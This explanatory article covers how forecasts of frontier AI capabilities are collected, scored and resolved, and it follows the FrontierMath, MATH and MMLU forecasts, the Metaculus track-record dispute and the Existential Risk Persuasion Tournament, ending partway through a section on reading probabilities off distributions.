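# Forecasts of frontier AI capabilities and how they resolved

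## How forecasts about AI are collected, scored and settled

A forecast of frontier AI capability is a prediction, with a number and a date, about what the most advanced AI systems will be able to do. Most such forecasts concern a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks on which AI systems receive a score. Others concern milestones, such as a gold medal at a mathematics olympiad or the year when machines can do every job better and more cheaply than people. Researchers have made predictions about AI since the field began, but usually without a probability or a rule for deciding who was right. Since about 2020, tournaments, websites and surveys have collected many thousands of forecasts that include both, and enough of the dates have passed to compare the forecasts with events. The results depend partly on the forecasters' incentives, the exact wording of the question, and the scoring formula.

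### Tournaments, platforms, markets and panels

In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities or numbers for future events, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. The tournament that shaped the field, Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), was about geopolitics. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored it from 2011 to 2015, and five teams competed on questions such as whether Syria would fall into civil war. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of forecasters. Its data cover 498 questions over four seasons, according to *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026). Anyone who took part often enough received $150, regardless of accuracy. Accurate forecasters gained status through leaderboards of the 20 best scores, as *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014)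 describes. In the 2022 tournament covered by the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants could gain by arguing persuasively as well as by forecasting accurately.

Metaculus, founded by two physical scientists, is an open platform where anyone can enter a probability and revise it until the question closes. The site publishes a Community Prediction, which is a median (the middle forecast of the group) that gives recent forecasts more weight. Tournament prizes depend on how far a person's scores beat everyone else's, added up over all questions and then squared, with zero for any question skipped. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, this rewards people for forecasting early and on every question. Copying the crowd would also earn a decent score, so staff often hide the Community Prediction for a while after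 a question opens.

Prediction markets reward forecasters with real or virtual money instead of a score. Traders buy shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability, and a trader profits only by estimating that probability more accurately than the current price. *Scoring Rules*, a page on the Alignment Forum, notes that the profit motive discourages people from forecasting on long-term questions, since their stake is tied up for years.

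Panels and surveys recruit forecasters directly. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, put monthly questions to 339 domain experts chosen for their knowledge of the subject rather than their forecasting record. For many questions, each expert gives a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile, which shows how unsure that person is. A panel can include prominent scientists who would never open an account on a forecasting site. An open survey depends much more on who happens to see the invitation. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, reported on 421 people they had reached mainly through Twitter, a mailing list and their own networks. Respondents could skip any question.

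### One question, from wording to resolution

One question in that survey was about FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a specialist hours, and a computer can check the answer. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) opened on 4 December 2024 and was set to close on 31 December 2025, with resolution (the official decision on the outcome) due the next day. The survey used this question, and the prediction market Manifold ran it under the same title.

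The best score was 2% when the survey opened. Within weeks OpenAI announced its o3 model, which the survey's organisers put at 24%, above the median of the forecasts they had received before the announcement. Manifold's first version of the market had a top range of 30 to 100%. By January 2025 traders gave that range an 89% chance, so the market was no longer very informative, and its creator opened another with narrower ranges.

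The resolution criteria are the written rules that define each outcome and name who decides it. Here the deciding source was AI Digest, the survey's publisher. That choice mattered because the developer and the benchmark's owner had published different scores. OpenAI reported 32% for its o3-mini model, using Python and its own scaffold (the software around a model that runs tools and manages repeated attempts). One trader said Epoch AI's own test gave less than half that and argued that companies have every incentive to inflate their results. Manifold had already settled the first market on OpenAI's figure. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says such gaps could also come from a stronger scaffold, more computing power, or a different set of problems (180 in OpenAI's runs and 290 in Epoch's).

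The writer of a question also has to specify the version of the benchmark. Epoch AI raised the amount of text a model could process per problem tenfold on 13 November 2025, seven weeks before the deadline. In June 2026 it corrected errors in 42% of the problems, and scores rose "across the board" (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Forecasters on a question spanning that date would have needed to know which version counted. For Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity tasks, Binksmith and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by tying the question to the tasks as first published in August 2024.

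The FrontierMath criteria allowed any tool or scaffold that gave the AI no systematic unfair advantage over human mathematicians, and capped the computing cost at the wages of a person doing the same work. They ruled out automatically grading many answers and keeping only the best one, because combining attempts can raise a score considerably. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* counted every problem that any model had solved on any run and got 57%, a figure no single system had reached. The criteria also had a contamination clause for models that had seen the problems in training. This was a practical concern because OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark and had access to all but 50 of the problems and solutions.

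The rules of another market, Manifold's *Top FrontierMath score in 2025?*, allowed systems that ran for a week or more and called for a rough consensus of AI experts on the score. Two markets on the same benchmark in the same year could therefore have correctly settled on different numbers.

Question writers also need to specify deadlines carefully (Metaculus assumes Coordinated Universal Time unless the question states otherwise) and allow for changes to the source. The AI Digest survey included a question on OpenAI's internal rating for persuasion risk, but OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, which left the question without an answer. Metaculus resolves a question as ambiguous when the facts are unclear and annuls it when the facts are clear but the question no longer fits them. Forecasters get no score in either case. Metaculus staff may also replace a defunct source with an equivalent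 one, which matters in the long disputes over the site's questions on general AI.

The FrontierMath result was 40.7%, and the survey's median forecast was 40%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. A yes/no version, Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, drew 293 forecasters and resolved No. Yes/no questions are easy to grade but discard most of the information in a score. This one would also have resolved No if the result had been 84%.

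### Turning an outcome into a score

Let *p* be the probability a forecaster gave, and let *o* be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The two common scores for yes/no questions are

$$\text{Brier score} = (p-o)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{log score} = \begin{cases}\ln p & \text{if } o=1\\ \ln(1-p) & \text{if } o=0\end{cases}$$

A lower Brier score is better. The log score is zero at best and falls without limit, so closer to zero is better. Take two forecasters, one at 10% and one at 30%:

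| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Log, event happens | Brier, no event | Log, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | −2.30 | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| 30% | 0.49 | −1.20 | 0.09 | −0.36 |

Both forecasters thought the event unlikely. If it happens, both score badly, and the one who said 10% scores worse. If it does not happen, that forecaster scores slightly better than the other.

Scoring forecasters by the probability they gave to the correct answer would reward them for misreporting their beliefs. In Metaculus's example of a fair die, someone who believes a six has a 17% chance scores 0.72 on average by forecasting 17%, and 0.80 by forecasting 5%. The Brier and log scores are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters do best on average by reporting the probabilities they believe.

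The log score and the Brier score differ in how they treat confidence. If a forecaster gives 99% to something that fails to happen, the log score is −4.6; at 99.9% it is −6.9. The Brier scores for the same two forecasts are nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.998. Metaculus prefers the log score because it is interested in events with probabilities below 10% or above 90%, where this difference matters. It also averages each person's score over the life of the question, so a forecaster who moves from 10% to 90% on the last day gets credit for the 90% forecast for only that day.

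Forecasts of a quantity or a date call for something else. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is

$$\text{CRPS} = \int_0^1 \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{o \le x\}\big)^2\,dx$$

Here *F*(*x*) is the probability the forecaster gave to a result of *x* or less, *o* is now the actual result, the bracketed term equals 1 when the result is at most *x* and 0 otherwise, and the range has been rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is in effect the average of the Brier scores for "will the result be at or below this threshold?" across every threshold in the range. Lower is again better. On FrontierMath, someone who was certain of 40% would have scored 0.007, and someone who was certain of 65.7% would have scored 0.25. A flat spread from 0 to 100%, the forecast of a person with no idea, would have scored 0.09, which is better than the confident forecast of 65.7%.

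### Medians, baselines and luck

Suppose two forecasters give an event probabilities of 10% and 30%, and their pooled forecast is 20%. If the event happens, the pooled forecast has a Brier score of 0.64, while the two individual scores average 0.65. If it doesn't happen, the figures are 0.04 and 0.05. The pooled score is 0.01 lower, and so better, in both cases because the Brier score squares each error, which gives large errors disproportionate weight.

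Over many questions, the median forecast of a larger group tends to beat most of its members. On any single yes/no question, about half the group will beat the median because they leaned further towards what happened. But it is a different half each time, and few people beat the median on fifty questions in a row. This fails when everyone errs in the same direction, a caveat Metaculus includes in its own explanation of why crowds do well. For AI, this is the most important caveat, because forecasters who read the same papers can all be surprised by the same model.

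A forecast's score also needs a baseline for comparison. Answering 50% to every yes/no question gives a Brier score of 0.25, which is a very low bar. For benchmarks, two baselines are more useful. "No change" repeats today's best score, and "continue the trend" extends the recent rate of progress, often on the log-odds scale, ln(*s*/(1−*s*)) for a benchmark score *s*, which has no upper limit. If forecasters cannot beat these baselines, their judgment has added nothing to simple extrapolation. The 2025 scoring of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament applied this test.

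On FrontierMath, for example, a forecast in January 2025 that repeated o3's score of 24% would have been 17 points too low. In February 2025, the median of 15 Metaculus forecasters was 65.7%, which was 25 points too high. The last estimate Metaculus shows, from 22 forecasters, was 42.4%, within two points of the final score.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen: for a well-calibrated forecaster,

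$$\Pr(o=1 \mid \text{forecast}=p) = p$$

so that events given 10% happen one time in ten. It follows that a single 10% event coming true shows very little. The forecaster expected one of those in every ten. What the event does supply is a likelihood ratio: it was three times as probable if 30% was the right number as if 10% was, so it should shift opinion towards the 30% forecaster by a factor of three. Twenty independent 10% forecasts of which six came true would be another matter, since luck alone produces that about once in ninety tries. AI questions are rarely that independent, though. The o3 announcement lifted the best reported scores on FrontierMath and on a software benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, at a stroke.

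Chance can affect a forecasting score even over dozens of questions. Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred of Metaculus, defending the site's record, simulated its 64 resolved yes/no questions on AI many times, assuming that the crowd's probabilities were exactly right. Nearly a quarter of the simulations produced a worse score than the crowd's actual 0.207. This rebuts the charge that the crowd was badly calibrated, but 64 questions are also too few to establish that it was well calibrated.

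### Who the superforecasters are

The same worry about luck hangs over the best-known group of forecasters. Superforecasters are people with a record of high accuracy in earlier tournaments. Murphy and colleagues give two ways in: a place in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of the ACE tournament, which is how most of them qualified, or very good results on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site whose operator adds its top performers to the pool. (*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* gives the yearly cut as the top 1%.)

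The Good Judgment Project could measure only its forecasters' past accuracy. Bowen (2022), in *Bayesian ranking and selection with applications to field studies*, shows that if they had all been about equally able, the top 2% would have been the lucky ones, and 98% of the "superforecasters" would not have belonged there. Follow-up research cited by Murphy and colleagues found that the superforecasters stayed ahead over several years of geopolitical questions. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*, provide more recent evidence of their skill. They gave 200 questions to superforecasters and members of the public, and found that the best language models of 2024 roughly matched the public's median but did significantly worse than the superforecasters' median. Most of this record concerns politics, economics and security over weeks or months, and the selection of superforecasters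 never tested anyone's knowledge of AI.

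## The first contests on benchmark scores: Hypermind and Metaculus, 2020 to 2023

In the early 2020s, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that funds work on the risks of advanced AI, paid for two contests on forecasting AI progress. The larger one ran on Metaculus and had 111 questions. The smaller one ran on Hypermind, a platform where forecasters earn money for accurate probabilities, and covered four benchmarks. Within a year, the Hypermind forecasters had missed the score on a mathematics benchmark by almost 38 points.

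### Four benchmarks on Hypermind

*AI Forecasting: One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes the contest that Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley opened in August 2021. Forecasters had until the end of September to predict the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. MATH consists of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in subjects from school to professional level. Something Something v2 tests whether a system recognises what happens in short videos. The fourth benchmark measures adversarial robustness, which is how often a system still correctly labels small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset after someone has altered them to fool it.

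MATH looked the hardest for machines. In August 2021 the best score was 6.9%, while computer science students had scored between 40% and 90%. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, the benchmark's creators had found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and they expected that substantial progress would require better algorithms. The best score on MMLU was 44%, by OpenAI's GPT-3, compared with 25% for guessing.

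The Hypermind crowd expected MATH to reach about 13% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt thought this was fast. He wrote at the time that the 2025 figure was a big update for him, and that he could not see how the forecasters were reasoning. The first results came in on 30 June 2022:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Forecast minus result | Result inside the 90% interval? |
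|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | −37.6 | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | −10.4 | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | −2.3 | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 70.4% | 66.6% | +3.8 | Yes |

The forecasters had considered any MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. The actual score almost reached the figure they expected for 2025, three years early. Only the robustness forecast was too high. Steinhardt found this pattern somewhat worrying because it suggested that capabilities were advancing faster than people expected and a safety property more slowly. But the robustness result was four points below the forecast on a single benchmark, and although it was somewhat in the tail of the forecast distribution, it was still inside the 90% interval.

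The MATH error was so large partly because of timing. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text, which Google published on the day the questions resolved. If Google had waited until 1 July, the official result would have been the previous record of about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. The crowd's forecast of 21% for June 2023 would still have been too low, because Minerva had already more than doubled it.

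### Were the forecasters just bad?

Steinhardt considered this possibility. With 60 to 70 participants, the prize pool of $5,000 per benchmark came to about $20 per person per question, which doesn't pay for much research. Hypermind's interface also limited how wide a distribution people could enter, so some of them may have looked more certain than they were. The participants may also have lacked the right skills, since professional forecasters mostly work on geopolitics.

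The limit on how wide forecasts could be probably mattered for MMLU. Eli Lifland, a participant who later helped run the AI Digest survey, had written "Why is the max SD so low???" in his notes on that question. He gave a 40% chance that the result would have fallen inside his 90% interval without the limit. For MATH, his forecast was narrower than the limit allowed, and he was 90% sure that the result would have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit.

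Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a good record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score. The team used a tool that put no limits on its distributions. The June 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of the team's forecast for 2026, which is the strongest evidence that the other forecasters were not simply careless.

Planned Obsolescence and Steinhardt sometimes call the Hypermind participants superforecasters. Most of them were not superforecasters in the usual sense, because Steinhardt recruited through Hypermind instead of Good Judgment, the company that maintains the pool of superforecasters. Lifland also declined the label. The contest is therefore weak evidence of how superforecasters would have done. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested that on the same benchmarks in 2022.

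What the forecasters lacked, I think one can fairly say, was a sense of how quickly new benchmarks fall.

Before the contest, researchers had tried only a couple of language models on MATH, and none had been prompted to write out its reasoning step by step. Low scores after so few attempts left room for a large jump. Such jumps had happened before. On LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the first paper. In *Personal forecasting retrospective*, Lifland (2022) admitted that he had given too little weight to the base rate of large jumps and underestimated how many easy improvements would follow the surge of interest after GPT-3. He still finished 70th of 146 in the contest's first year, slightly above average, because nearly everyone else also got MATH and MMLU wrong.

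### The second year

Steinhardt then made forecasts of his own. He and his students spent an hour listing considerations and arguing about them, and he published the reasoning as *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (2022). For MATH he started from the trend. The record had risen by about 2.9 points a month, and a further year at that pace would give

$$50.3 + 12 \times 2.9 = 85.1\%.$$

On other benchmarks, progress had usually slowed after the first big jump. If progress continued at 60% of its earlier pace, the result would be 71%. He also added up specific possible improvements, such as training on more mathematical text or choosing better among several answers from the same model, and could easily imagine a total gain of 14 points. He gave a 12% chance of no significant progress.

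DeepMind's Chinchilla held the record on MMLU. Minerva did much better on the science and mathematics questions, so a model with the strengths of both would score about 74% without any new ideas. A year of progress at three quarters of the usual pace would raise that to 85%. He estimated 79% from his list of other easy gains, and leaned towards a median of 83%.

| Benchmark | Hypermind, July 2022 | Metaculus, July 2022 | Result, June 2023 |
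|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 64.1% | 74% | 69.6% |
| MMLU | 72.5% | about 83% | 86.4% |

In *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (2023), Steinhardt reported that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his own distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so his forecast was slightly too high on MATH and too low on MMLU. He ranked Metaculus forecasters just ahead of himself. Hypermind's crowd came last, although it had an extra month to forecast and could read what he had published. It did well on MATH, where its distribution was narrower than his and still contained the result. On MMLU its forecast was 14 points too low, and for the second year running the result was far outside its distribution.

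Two questions are a small sample, and Steinhardt had commissioned the contest, written his own forecasts and judged the outcome. He had called forecasting questions he would also resolve "perhaps a bit sketchy". He had published his reasoning in advance, so it could be checked against the results, and it was mostly right. GPT-4, OpenAI's new model, brought most of the gains he had listed. He had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data, and that a new record-holder can be worse in some respects than the old one. GPT-4's mathematical version, for example, had trained on far less specialised text than Minerva.

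He also changed his view of experts in the second year. In 2022 he had argued that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse than Hypermind's crowd. His evidence was his own surprise at the forecasts, his impression that colleagues expected slower progress than he did, and a remark from someone who thought MATH was pointless because it was so far out of reach. A year later, the AI experts who gave formal forecasts had done better than the generalists. He attributed this partly to which experts volunteer to forecast and partly to effort, since he had earlier been comparing casual conversations with carefully considered forecasts.

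### What counted as a MATH score

The 69.6% score came from OpenAI researchers who had trained GPT-4 to write solutions in separate steps. They scored about 10 points higher when they used a second model to pick the best answer, but Steinhardt excluded that result because they had trained the system on data the rules did not allow.

A few weeks after the deadline, other researchers reported that GPT-4 scored 84.3% when it could write and run code. One of the benchmark's creators said this did not count because many competitions ban calculators, the human scores used for comparison came from people without them, and a short program can try a thousand candidate answers until one fits. Steinhardt replied that he saw nothing in the text of the Metaculus question that ruled it out. The creator had stated the restriction in early 2022, in a comment under a different Metaculus question. If the paper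 had appeared before the deadline, the result would have differed by almost 15 points depending on whether code was allowed, which is more than the Hypermind crowd's error on MMLU.

Another difficulty is that some of the best-informed people cannot take part in questions like these, or cannot use what they know. One contest participant said he had known GPT-4's MMLU score many months before OpenAI published it, so he stayed out of that question. One reader replied that a prediction market should welcome such information. Another answered that someone who has signed a confidentiality agreement must keep the information secret, even if sharing it would help the market.

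### The argument over Metaculus's record

Metaculus had done well on two questions, but people were already arguing about its wider record on AI. In July 2021, the forecaster Charles Dillon reviewed 64 resolved AI questions to see whether the errors tended in one direction. He found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected more progress than occurred. A year later, Lifland cited this as a reason not to conclude too much from MATH and MMLU.

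In March 2023 an independent analyst examined the accuracy of Metaculus's forecasts on AI questions. The site's public track record then showed a Brier score of 0.237 for its Community Prediction on these questions, against 0.25 for answering 50% every time, and the analyst concluded that the crowd performed close to randomly. A recalculation from 33 yes/no questions gave 0.230. The same analysis reported a better score, 0.168, for the Metaculus Prediction, which gives more weight to people with a good record and then moves the result further from 50% to correct for the caution of crowds.

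Metaculus replied that the critic had used only a small subset of its AI questions. Its staff collected every resolved question in any of four AI categories, which came to 64 yes/no questions and 88 about a number or a date. On this larger set the Community Prediction scored 0.207:

| Forecast | Brier score, yes/no questions | CRPS, numerical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
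| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Someone with no idea | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The Brier score itself offers a way to test the phrase "near chance". Suppose a forecaster says *p*. If the event really has probability *p*, the expected score is

$$p(1-p) = 0.25 - (p-0.5)^2,$$

and if the outcome is a coin flip that has nothing to do with the forecast, the expected score is

$$0.25 + (p-0.5)^2.$$

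On average, a forecaster who knows nothing and still moves away from 50% gets a Brier score worse than 0.25, and one who picks probabilities at random gets 0.33. In Metaculus's simulation, a perfectly calibrated crowd beat the actual score of 0.207 about three times in four, which suggests an expected score near 0.19. The same forecasts would have scored about 0.31 on average if the outcomes had been coin flips. Chance moves the average over 64 independent questions by only about 0.03, so 0.207 does not fit a crowd that was guessing.

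Coin flips are an easy opponent, however. In the critic's sample, 36.5% of the yes/no questions on AI had resolved Yes. Someone who knew that one number and gave it as the answer every time would have scored

$$0.365 \times 0.635 = 0.232,$$

about the same as the crowd's 0.230 or 0.237. If the larger set had a similar share of Yes outcomes, the Community Prediction beat this baseline by 0.025, a margin that luck could supply. The Metaculus Prediction beat it by 0.05. So "near chance" was wrong as a description of the site's forecasts, but there is a fair complaint close to it: the plain median of the crowd may have known little more about these questions than how often such things happen.

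Scores also depend on when forecasts are scored. Across all topics, the Community Prediction had a Brier score of about 0.126 when averaged over the whole time a question was open, and about 0.092 at resolution, when much of the news was known. The track-record page showed scores at resolution by default. The scores in the dispute over AI questions were averaged over time, which is a harder test and more useful to anyone who wants advance warning.

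On numerical questions the margin over ignorance looks larger. A CRPS of 0.096 is 44% below the baseline, while a Brier score of 0.207 is only 17% below its own. For a flat forecast over a range from 0 to 1, the CRPS works out to

$$\frac{o^3 + (1-o)^3}{3},$$

where *o* is the result. This is 0.083 if the result lands in the middle of the range and 0.333 if it lands at either end. If results were spread evenly over the range, the average would be 0.167, close to the 0.172 in the table. So the ranges did not give the answers away. But a flat forecast belongs to someone who does not even know today's value. For a benchmark score, the tougher comparison is with "no change" or with the recent trend, and neither side of the argument made it.

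The more sophisticated forecast did slightly worse than the plain median on these numerical questions, 0.103 against 0.096, and fell behind more clearly under the log score. A co-author of the reply explained that the crowd had been overconfident on its worst numerical questions about AI. The adjustment that moves forecasts away from the middle increased this overconfidence, which the log score penalizes more heavily.

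Both sides also averaged results over very different kinds of questions. Metaculus's AI categories include company funding, export bans, laws and the popularity of research fields, as well as technical progress. Metaculus warned that a good record over the whole set does not guarantee a good forecast on any one question.

### The AI progress tournament

A few months later, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed forecasts by category and showed patterns that the averages had hidden. The tournament was the larger of two contests funded by Open Philanthropy, which commissioned the forecasts from Metaculus in 2019 and also recommended a $121,124 contract for Hypermind to work with Metaculus on the tournament. The questions had horizons from six months to more than six years. The analysis covered the 69 of 111 questions that had resolved unambiguously by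 June 2023, using the Metaculus Prediction at the time each question closed.

For each question he looked at where the result fell in the forecast distribution. If forecasts have no bias, results land at every percentile equally often, and a run of results in the upper half means that people expected too little. On some questions a lower number meant faster progress, and he reversed those. Over all 69 questions he found no sign of bias. By category there was plenty:

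| Category | Typical question | Direction of the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on a machine-learning test | Too low |
| Computing power | Performance per dollar of the best graphics chips; total power of the 500 fastest supercomputers | Too high |
| Research output | Number of new papers in a subfield by a given date | Too high |
| Economics | Market value of technology companies | Slightly too high, within chance |

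The errors had cancelled out. Prieto suggested that AI might be improving surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while the attention it received and its effects on the world lagged behind, but then doubted this explanation. Most of the 500 fastest supercomputers run numerical simulations, and some of the top ones have no graphics chips. The number of papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth, so a forecaster who overestimated it hadn't necessarily overrated AI. Most of the questions also came due before, or very soon after, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Lifland, who ranked 15th in the tournament, thought it mostly tested how well forecasters could extend a trend and put a sensible spread around it. He had lost points on paper counts because he forgot that they are seasonal.

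Prieto measured accuracy with a version of the log score in which higher is better and a flat forecast gets zero. The average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus, and about 70% of the forecasts beat the flat one. He concluded that the crowd had only narrowly beaten chance, despite the prize money.

Peter Mühlbacher of Metaculus objected to both comparisons. Even a perfect forecast for the sum of two dice would beat a flat forecast only two times in three, because the rarer totals sometimes come up, so 70% is not a sign of weak forecasting. Many of the AI questions had also closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on the site. Scoring them at closing time compares forecasts made a year ahead with forecasts made days ahead. These objections weaken the claim about accuracy but not the finding about direction.

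Neither the size of the crowd nor the horizon made a measurable difference. The questions had between 25 and 100 forecasters each, and Prieto suspected that above 25 or so an extra person adds very little. The result on horizon is limited evidence, because he compared questions that resolved within a year of closing with others that took about two, and the 42 questions still open included the most distant ones. The tournament had not yet tested forecasts over five or six years. Nuño Sempere, himself a forecaster, called excellent forecasters an imperfect fit for long-term questions in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023).

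When the forecasts were too high, they tended to be much too high. In those cases, the result was more likely to fall below the crowd's 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th, although a calibrated crowd would see results in the higher range four times as often. Among the biggest errors, Prieto saw no near misses comparable to Minerva, which arrived on the last possible day.

He also compared the tournament with a smaller series that Metaculus had run in late 2019 and early 2020 for a mix of its best forecasters and AI safety experts. They averaged 1.77 on 11 numerical questions, much better than the tournament's 0.70, and showed no bias. On 23 yes/no questions there was a faint sign that they had been too cautious. The series had few questions, and they differed from the tournament's, so the gap is weak evidence on whether expertise or prize money matters more.

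### After 2023

Later results on MATH extended the pattern of benchmark forecasts that were too low. The Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?* (Barnett, 2021) resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025. The final Community Prediction was 95%, but by then the answer was practically known. For June 2025, the Hypermind crowd had forecast 52% in 2021, and the Metaculus median had been 88% in July 2022. Metaculus's dated questions on MATH and MMLU closed on 29 June 2025 and then awaited resolution.

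A later Metaculus benchmark forecast, for FrontierMath in February 2025, was 25 points too high rather than too low.

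## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people, more than half of them superforecasters, to put probabilities on threats to humanity from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The group was larger than the Hypermind crowd, whose first results Steinhardt published that summer, and it forecast two of the same benchmarks. Most of the questions resolve in 2030 or later, but a minority, including several on AI benchmarks, came due by mid-2025. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether short-run accuracy helps show whose long-run forecasts to believe.

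### Participants, stages and pay

The tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The full report's breakdown of the experts by field adds up to 80, with 32 in AI, 15 who study long-run risks in general, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and 9 in climate. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) swaps the two totals, and other summaries repeat the error.

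The organisers recruited experts by writing to university departments, research labs and organisations working on existential risk, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people replied, and two analysts screened them by publications and work history. The resulting group was not typical of its fields. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement with a strong interest in existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The AI experts were also willing to spend months discussing these risks, so they were probably more inclined than their colleagues to expect fast AI progress.

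Accounts also differ on the number of questions. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives 59, while the institute's later scoring gives 172. Counting each date separately would explain most of the difference, since one numbered question often covered several dates. For example, *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* shows that Question 46 asked how much computing for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050.

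Participants went through four stages. They first forecast alone, then joined a team of only superforecasters or only experts and forecast again. In the third stage, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for a second round of debate. A final round of revisions closed on 31 October 2022. Each team also wrote a rationale summarising its members' arguments for higher and lower forecasts.

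The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions due in 2024 and 2030, to be awarded once those dates had passed. For questions that nobody can check for decades, they used reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting what other participants will forecast. The reasoning is that careful people tend towards the best-supported answer, so anyone trying to predict their forecasts has a reason to look for that answer too. However, this method also rewards people who are only good at guessing the prevailing opinion. The organisers gave bonuses to participants who predicted others' forecasts well and also wrote persuasive rationales.

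### Did anyone persuade anyone?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reported that few participants had changed their minds, even among the most active. If anything, the superforecasters came to agree more with each other, while the AI experts came to agree less. One question asked for the date of the first "advanced AI", a single system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions well in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play. Hadshar reports that the spread among the superforecasters' median dates shrank by 38% over the tournament, while the spread among the AI experts' grew by 35%. Nine AI experts answered that question, so one or two changed forecasts could have produced much of the growth.

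Some participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format. One said he received feedback on his notes more than a week after writing them, when he had forgotten his reasoning, and described his team as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another doubted that written comments, hours or days apart, could settle anything so complicated. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, which must have left some merged teams short of people to argue the experts' side.

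Discussion did change the forecasts on the question about computing costs, but it made the experts less accurate. They began with much higher forecasts than the superforecasters for spending on the largest AI experiment. After the debate, the experts lowered their forecasts substantially and the superforecasters raised theirs a little. By July 2023, actual spending had already passed the superforecasters' figure for the end of 2024.

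On MATH, the superforecasters moved in the right direction, though perhaps not because of anyone's arguments. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* reports that their first-stage 95th percentile for the 2024 score was 55%. Google's Minerva had just reached 50.3%, so anyone who had heard of it would have been giving 95% odds against a gain of five more points in two and a half years. More likely, many hadn't heard of it. Steinhardt suggested that they might have run out of time, and that the AI experts, whose first forecasts were much higher, may have seen the news. By the last stage, at least one participant was citing the Hypermind results to the others as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

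### The forecasts of AI and what happened

The final forecasts closed thirty days before OpenAI released ChatGPT and about four and a half months before it released GPT-4. Nobody outside a few companies knew how good the next models were. The Hypermind participant who already knew GPT-4's MMLU score also took part in this tournament.

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 questions that had resolved by then. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual AI results. QuALITY, the only benchmark here that Hypermind had not covered, tests whether a system can answer questions about passages thousands of words long. The olympiad question asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the institute counted the gold-level results of July 2025 as meeting that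 condition.

| Question | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 2024 | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU, 2024 | 25.0% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY, 2024 | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

Both groups had expected slower progress on all four questions, and the superforecasters were further off each time.

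### Reading a probability off a distribution

Nobody in the tournament typed in "21.4%". For a score or a date, each participant gave five numbers: the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of what they expected. Joining them up gives a curve *F*(*x*), the probability of a result of *x* or less. Any exact score, say 88.37%, has a probability close to zero, so the useful quantity is the probability of a result at least as good as the one that occurred:

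$$P(\text{score} \ge x) = 1 - F(x).$$

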